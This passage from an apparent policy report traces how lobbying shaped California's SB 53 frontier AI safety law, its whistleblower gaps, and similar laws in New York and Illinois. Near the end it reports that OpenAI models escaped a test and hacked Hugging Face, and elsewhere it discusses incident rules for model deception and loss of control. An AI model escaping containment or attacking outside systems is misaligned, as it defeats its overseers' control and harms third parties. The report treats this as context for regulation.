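| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | The three associations | Any materially false or misleading statement | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly met |
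| Do not count harmless access to model weights as an incident | BSA | Any unauthorised access | Only access that results in death or injury | Met, and exceeded |
| Make the 15-day deadline flexible | The three associations | 15 days from discovery | Still 15 days, but the company may amend its report | Mostly refused |
| Judge model risk, not developer size | The three associations | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Refused |
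| Exempt developers from responsibility for models that others modify | The three associations | No such exemption | No such exemption | Refused |
| Allow wider redactions | The three associations | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance | The same grounds | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to correct violations | The three associations | 30 days, for a first minor violation | None | Refused |
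| Penalise only material failures | The three associations | Lower penalties for minor violations | Up to $1 million, depending on severity | Refused |
| Have no special whistleblower rules for AI | The three associations, in September | Special rules | Special rules for fewer employees | Refused |
| Do not treat loss of control as a catastrophic risk | Chamber of Progress | Included | Included | Refused |

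The table leaves out the requests to stop the bill altogether, which the Legislature and Newsom refused.

### Where the wording matches most closely

The risk definition is some of the best evidence that the associations' July letter influenced the text. The associations suggested six exclusions: blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, contributions to harm that were not material, cyber threats, and "federation operation", apparently a slip for federal operations. The final definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Three matches from one short list are unlikely to be a coincidence, although AI companies may have suggested the same exclusions.

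Wiener did not accept the rest of the list in full. Extortion, which includes blackmail, and theft by false pretense still count. Cyberattacks do too, but only if the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas the July bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" one. A model that helped a human hacker cause a billion dollars of damage would apparently fall outside the final law's definition. This is a large concession, because people can use AI for serious cyberattacks without leaving it to act alone.

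The changes to the transparency reports also closely match what the associations asked for. They had offered only model cards and "a high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments". Under the final law, a large developer can use a model card, and must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under its framework. It no longer has to disclose how much access those evaluators had before release, or whether it restricted what they could say. In September the associations thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail in the safety plans and moving to summaries in the reports, which is evidence that they had wanted these changes.

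The safety plans became less specific, though both the July text and the final law list ten subjects for them to cover. Wiener removed the questions about how to shut down models and whether outsiders could reproduce a company's assessments. He added national and international standards, and internal governance. In August, BSA had recommended a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the national standards may partly reflect BSA's advice.

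Wiener conceded more to BSA on stolen model weights than its example of a clerical error justified. The law requires developers to report unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights without hurting anyone at the time, the developer would not have to tell the state under this part of the definition. If the thief later used the model to cause harm, the developer might not know that the harm was connected to the theft.

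Wiener narrowed two other kinds of reportable incident. Loss of control that damages only property is no longer reportable unless the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Deception by a model is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". These changes partly address Chamber of Progress's complaint about rules based on what a model might do instead of what it had done.

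### What the opponents did not get

The three associations did not win the demand they put first in both letters, which was to judge models by their risk rather than developers by their size. The bill kept a revenue threshold, which had risen to $500 million by 2 September. On 5 September, Wiener added lighter duties for frontier developers below that figure. This brought the bill slightly closer to the associations' request for rules on "all frontier models", but the safety frameworks still apply only to large companies.

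One of their successes may have made this problem worse. When Wiener replaced the Attorney General's power with advice from the Department of Technology, he also removed the Attorney General's duty to alert the Legislature to dangerous smaller developers, a duty the sponsors had relied on. The department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, which are supposed to cover models at the frontier and "well-resourced" developers. The department could still warn about a small company, but no provision specifically requires it to.

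The new arrangement almost completely met the associations' objections to the old one. The Department of Technology must review the evidence every year from 2027, and the Legislature decides how to respond. The department must also follow federal definitions where they are consistent with the law's purposes.

The associations did worse on enforcement. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, as staff said, but the $10 million maximum had applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For a first violation of that kind, the maximum was already $1 million.

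The maximum penalty for less serious violations rose. In the July text, it was $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or for an unknowing one that did. An unknowing violation that created no such risk, such as publishing a document late, carried a maximum of $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct its first one. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million for all of these violations and no correction period. The amount must depend on the violation's severity, so a court would be unlikely to impose close to $1 million for a late document. But the associations had asked for leniency on paperwork errors, and the final law offers less of it than the July text.

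No opponent is known to have asked for this trade. It may have been a side effect of replacing several tiers with one simple rule. Smaller frontier developers did better, because the civil penalties section applies only to large ones.

Wiener also left some smaller requests unanswered. The deadline for reporting an incident still runs from "discovering" it, although BSA had asked what that meant. Companies must still explain their redactions, a requirement Chamber of Progress had opposed. Developers get no general exemption when someone else modifies their model, though they may be covered by the exclusion for harm that their model did not materially contribute to.

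### Audits and whistleblower coverage, version by version

The Legislature handled the audits and the whistleblower protections differently. The dates below, from LegiScan's history of the bill, are when each text took effect.

| Text | Third-party audits | Who had whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 23 May | None | Staff who reported a "critical risk" |
| 8 July | None | Employees and officers of large developers, plus contractors, advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk |
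| 17 July | Yearly from 2030 | The same people, but only at companies with revenue above $100 million |
| 2 September | None | Probably the same people, but only above $500 million |
| 5 September, and as signed | None | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, at any frontier developer |

The audits were in the bill for less than seven weeks. They were added the day after the privacy committee's hearing and removed after the Appropriations Committee's decision on 29 August. Transformer reported in early September that legislators had removed them the week before. The floor analysis of the 2 September text is consistent with this, since it repeats the first five items from the July summary of the privacy committee's amendments almost word for word but omits the sixth, the audits.

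The final law still mentions outside assessment. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but a company could comply by stating that it used none.

The whistleblower changes are harder to date. The 2 September analysis still described protections for "employees and contractors", while the first analysis of the 5 September text mentioned only employees. This suggests Wiener removed contractors between those dates. The evidence is imperfect because staff reused old passages. The 2 September analysis even included a duty for computing-cluster operators from SB 1047 that was never part of SB 53. Transformer's article also described the bill as covering independent contractors and other outsiders, which makes the later date more likely.

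Removing contractors was one of several changes made to these protections on or shortly before 5 September. The July bill covered every employee of a large developer, but the final one covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Wiener also deleted a clause that would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that helped them assess catastrophic risks. Committee staff pointed out that auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by trying to make it misbehave) would have no protection under the amended bill. Employees who reported a danger now also needed reasonable cause to believe it was "specific and substantial".

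Other changes went in the opposite direction. Wiener restored whistleblower protections for employees of smaller developers, whom the revenue threshold had excluded. He told the September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, that the protections would also apply to smaller models. The final law also makes clear that employees outside the protected group keep their existing right to report legal violations.

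Wiener's term "covered employee" resembles the "covered person" in the associations' July letter, but it describes a much smaller group and leaves out contractors. The associations had asked for a different definition, but the narrower one did address their concern that too many people would qualify.

### What else could explain the changes?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the amendments is lobbying by AI companies, which wanted many of the same things as the associations that represented them. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to count a federal safety agreement or the EU's code of practice as compliance. One late addition to the law is closer to that request than to the three associations' letters. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of the state's rules, but only for incident reporting, and only if the standard is about as strict or stricter.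 The EU code does not qualify, so if the addition was a response to OpenAI, it gave the company only a small part of what it wanted.

The governor's office is a better explanation than the associations' objections for some of the changes to state agencies' roles. The associations had objected to the Attorney General's power over scope, but their July letter did not object to sending the Attorney General incident reports. On 5 September, Wiener moved both jobs from the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, to the Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services, which answer to the governor. The administration had its own reasons to care about the moves, although there is no direct evidence that it requested them.

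Cost does not explain the move well. The Department of Justice had expected to spend about $2 million a year under the earlier text. After the change, the Appropriations Committee estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year, with further costs at the other two agencies. Cost is also a weak explanation for dropping the audits, even though they were removed in the Appropriations Committee. Developers would have paid the auditors, and the department's cost estimate in the 2 September analysis does not mention audits.

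Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave another explanation for the final amendments at the September hearing. He said they addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", added duties for smaller ones and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. Some of the changes fit those recommendations. The group had advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those of existing technology, which supports excluding information that anyone can find elsewhere.

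But several of the most important changes went against the working group's advice on outside assessment, near misses and developer size. Wiener dropped the audits, limited reports of stolen weights to cases of injury, and accepted a higher revenue threshold. Pressure from industry or the administration is a more likely reason for these changes than the group's report.

### How strong is the evidence for each change?

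Except for the move of incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, every change in this table is on the committee's list or part of an item on it, so the committee's phrase about "opposition concerns" applies. Because the phrase covers nearly every change, the grades depend mainly on how well each one matches a known request in content and timing, and on whether someone else had an equally good reason to want it.

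| Change | Match with the opponents' requests | Other likely causes | Evidence of opponents' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed plans and reports | Close wording, and the associations thanked Wiener | AI companies | Strong |
| Exclusions from catastrophic risk | Three of six items on the associations' list | AI companies, working group | Strong |
| Audits removed | Same content, eight days after BSA's letter | AI companies, governor's office | Fairly strong |
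| Attorney General's power over scope removed | Same content, about eight weeks after the July letter | Governor's office | Moderate |
| Contractors removed | Similar content, about eight weeks after the July letter | AI companies | Moderate |
| Harmless access to weights no longer reportable | Same concern, about two weeks after BSA's letter, but a broader change | AI companies | Moderate |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | Conflicts with the three associations' main demand | Concern for startups, mid-sized developers | Weak |
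| Incident reports moved to the Office of Emergency Services | No known request | Governor's office | Unsupported |

The timing of the amendments is limited evidence of whose request prompted them. Wiener could amend the bill only at certain stages, so a request made in July and one made in late August could both take effect on 5 September. The audits were removed eight days after BSA's letter, which suggests a link, but CalChamber had already objected to them on 16 July, the day the committee approved them. The Appropriations Committee's decision was the next good opportunity to remove them.

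Whether the higher revenue threshold answered the opponents' demands depends on which opponents the committee meant. Raising it made the bill worse by the three associations' argument. But Chamber of Progress had warned about burdens on startups, and a higher threshold would help companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. No opponent's letter is known to have asked for a $500 million threshold. The change could have come from the general complaint about startups, a private request from a mid-sized developer, or a proposal from the governor's staff.

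## Who was satisfied with the final law, and who was not?

The sponsors celebrated SB 53 and several large AI developers praised it, but the trade associations remained critical. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had both supported the bill, regretted its narrower whistleblower protections. By December 2025, AI companies were urging New York to bring its own stricter bill closer to SB 53.

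### Reactions at the signing

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group was "incredibly proud" of its work on the bill, according to KQED. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, called the bill's passage a win for California and "the AI industry as a whole" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) gave more space to CalCompute than to the safety rules. In it, Teri Olle welcomed "the creation of a public option for computing power", though the law only provides for a plan for one.

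The trade associations were much less enthusiastic. CCIA and Chamber of Progress had asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Lima-Strong. Ahmad Thomas of SVLG said the group would keep working with the state so that new laws "don't impose undue burdens" on innovative companies. Two weeks after the signing, CCIA (2025) wrote that it "remains concerned" about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and AB 853, the law on labelling AI-generated content. CCIA named no provision of SB 53 that it wanted changed, and wrote mainly to ask for vetoes of two other bills. KQED listed CalChamber and TechNet among the opponents but quoted neither.

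Some of the associations' members sounded more positive. Meta, which belongs to CCIA, called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. OpenAI, a member of BSA, said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The quote probably refers to the clause that lets a federal standard replace the state's rules on incident reports. Companies have a reason to be polite about a law once they have to deal with the agencies that enforce it, so these statements are weak evidence that Meta and OpenAI had wanted the law.

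### The split over whistleblowers

Former supporters criticized the whistleblower protections most sharply. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing them threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had expected "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections, and was disappointed that they covered only some employees and some kinds of threat. Rosenberg said SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed.

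Gandhi defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting developers' trade secrets. He also thought covering more people would lead to more misuse.

The trade-secret argument is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 never protected leaks to the public. The California Legislature's final text protects only reports made to certain officials and responsible colleagues. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, and state officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before sharing the reports with other parts of government. Contractors with the same rights could therefore have revealed few secrets to competitors. Gandhi's point about numbers is stronger, because protecting more people would probably have led to more complaints, including some unfounded ones.

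Leaving contractors out of the whistleblower protections was also bad for safety. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, notes that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. These contractors are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous model first. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

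### Does protection begin only after harm?

The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The list determines what a developer must report to the state and helps define which employees get the special protection, but it does not limit what those employees may report. The San Francisco Public Press misread it as such a limit when it reported that employees had protection only if a problem had already caused injury or death, or if they predicted a catastrophe.

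Under the California Legislature's text, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of SB 53's rules for developers. Neither requires anyone to have been hurt, because a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet, and a company can break its own safety framework months before anything goes wrong. The newspaper's comparison table listed violations of the law as reportable but still described employees as unprotected before harm occurs.

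Rosenberg said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But an employee may still find it hard to judge whether a new kind of risk threatens more than 50 people, and could lose their job if they are wrong.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, made a similar error about the incidents but had stronger objections to the rest of the law. One objection was that it excludes lawful federal activity, which can still be dangerous, as nuclear testing in Nevada was. Luskin preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would cover contractors and set no minimum number of deaths.

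California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law.

| Who reports | What they report | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with no law broken | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Covered employee | A violation of SB 53 | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
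| Any other employee | A violation of SB 53 or another law | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Any other employee | A catastrophic danger, with no law broken | No |
| Any employee | A smaller danger, with no law broken | No |
| Contractor | Any of these | No, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee |

The Institute for Law & AI saw "only partial success" in the law's whistleblower protections. It considered their main achievement to be the wider range of problems that employees can report. SB 53 created new legal duties, so an employee who tells the authorities that a company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, or hidden a serious incident, is now reporting a violation of the law.

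The institute's criticisms were more specific than the newspaper's. It objected that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify as catastrophic, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The law does not make clear how many people count as covered employees, so a court may have to decide. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit might deter it more. The institute thought a whistleblower who won could get damages, though Luskin found that the law did not specify back pay or compensation.

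Companies' duty to report incidents is the part of SB 53 that mostly applies only after harm has occurred. The Public Press was right that this changed the bill from an early-warning system into something closer to a record of disasters. The state may now have no way to learn of a near miss except from insiders, which makes them more important under the final law than they would have been under the July text.

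### An example: stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose a product designer at a large frontier developer learns that hackers have copied the weights of an unreleased model. The theft has hurt nobody so far. The designer tells the attorney general, and the company fires the designer for it.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection probably would not cover a product designer, because that job does not involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague in information security might qualify, even if not on the safety team. The law's whistleblower provisions count a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that security staff work to prevent such thefts.

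The designer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule (Counsel Stack, *California Labor Code § 1102.5*). The employee can report to a government agency, and *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains that an employer may not punish them for doing so. The designer does not have to show that anyone was injured.

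The designer might point to at least two violations. The hackers probably committed a crime, and Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide to the state's employment law, notes that protected reports now include those involving only co-workers or third parties. The company may also have broken SB 53, which requires it to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, and to follow that framework. If the hackers got in because the company had skipped a safeguard it had promised, the designer would be reporting a violation. The company had no duty to report the theft itself to the state, because nobody died or was injured.

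The designer is therefore probably protected, contrary to what the Public Press's account would suggest. Small changes to the facts could lead to a different result:

- A contractor who made the same report would have neither protection.
- Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist instead.
- If the designer had warned that weak security might lead to a theft, and the weakness broke no law or promise, section 1102.5 would not apply. A covered employee could give the same warning, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the weakness posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

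An employee would need to know a lot of law to work this out before speaking up. That uncertainty may discourage more reports than the gaps do.

### Who wanted New York to copy SB 53?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and covered developers with large training costs even if they had little revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to act on it, and New York's rules allowed her to negotiate changes with its sponsors before signing.

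According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz, pressed New York Governor Kathy Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also reported that unnamed AI companies and startups had suggested this. In public, the super PAC ran advertisements against Alex Bores, one of the bill's authors, warning that it would "crush jobs".

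The evidence that trade associations asked for alignment is much thinner. Most of the groups with known positions wanted Hochul to reject the bill:

- CCIA asked for a veto in June 2025 (CCIA (2025) objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models). Wiener had not yet expanded SB 53, so it was not yet an alternative.
- NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto too, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.
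- The American Innovators Network was still pressing Hochul to reject the bill in November, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. It had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year.

Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, came closest to supporting alignment with California's law. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said that largely aligning it with that law was "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". But the group may not have asked for so close a copy. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quoted unnamed sources who said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group wanted.

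### What New York adopted

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Bores and his co-author, Senator Andrew Gounardes, then won some provisions back. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares New York's law with SB 53. New York took California's definition of catastrophic risk, $500 million revenue threshold, transparency reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It also copied California's narrow rule on reporting stolen weights, which Gounardes's office had tried to avoid, according to a later article in the San Francisco Public Press.

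New York's law is stricter in several respects, though. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power no California agency has under SB 53. Companies must also describe their safety measures in "detail", a word legislators added, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). CalChamber and its allies had asked Wiener to remove very similar wording from SB 53.

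The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had removed one from the bill before these negotiations. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken the law. A contractor who tests models may therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California, despite SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

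Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" in January 2026 and boasted that New York had adopted California's approach. Bores, by contrast, said New York had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in industry had claimed it was.

### Illinois and Congress in 2026

Illinois's SB 315 followed the Californian and New York laws but added yearly audits by an independent third party, a requirement that Wiener had dropped from SB 53 in 2025. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, supported the Illinois bill and recommended amendments. OpenAI and Anthropic also testified in favour, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

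The trade associations concentrated on the audits. TechNet objected that no national standards existed for them. Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, said they broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". His group was now defending Hochul's rewritten version of the RAISE Act, six months after asking her to reject the bill. Kudon also said audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. This was a poor argument, because the audits applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

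CCIA (2026) wrote to Illinois Governor JB Pritzker asking him to veto the bill. It did not object to the safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports that Illinois had taken from the earlier laws. It argued only that, before requiring audits, Illinois should find out whether qualified auditors and usable standards existed, as Virginia was doing. BSA had made much the same argument to California in August 2025. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The first audits are due in 2028.

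In Congress, SB 53 became part of an argument for limiting state laws. On 2 June OpenAI published a plan to write the main provisions of the three states' laws into federal law and then stop states from setting their own rules. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also calls for a federal framework, which it says would help startups.

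Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal proposal on frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its ban on state laws.

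### Acceptable, or only better than the alternative?

| Group | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Oppose unless amended, then sought a veto | Sought a veto | Sought a veto over the audits |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | No known position | Objected to the audits |
| American Innovators Network | Critical after the signing | Sought its rejection | Objected to the audits |
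| Tech:NYC | No known position | Lobbied against it, then welcomed the rewrite | No known position |
| OpenAI | Asked for federal or European compliance to count | Reportedly sought alignment with SB 53 | Supported it, including the audits |

Asking New York to copy SB 53 is poor evidence that a company liked the law. Large developers already had to comply with it in California, so a close copy would cost them little, while the original RAISE Act could have cost much more. Even a company that would have preferred no law had good reason to make this request.

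The Illinois debate is more informative. CCIA and TechNet had fought many of SB 53's rules a year earlier, but their known objections to the Illinois bill were to its audits. This suggests they had come to see the other rules as tolerable, or at least had given up on stopping them. That falls short of support, since CCIA still wanted Pritzker to veto the whole bill.

Some developers went further than their trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law even with its audits. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This request is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid stricter laws, though it followed an embarrassing incident. OpenAI had also already proposed that Congress make the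 states' rules, including SB 53's requirements, binding nationwide and bar states, including California, from going further.
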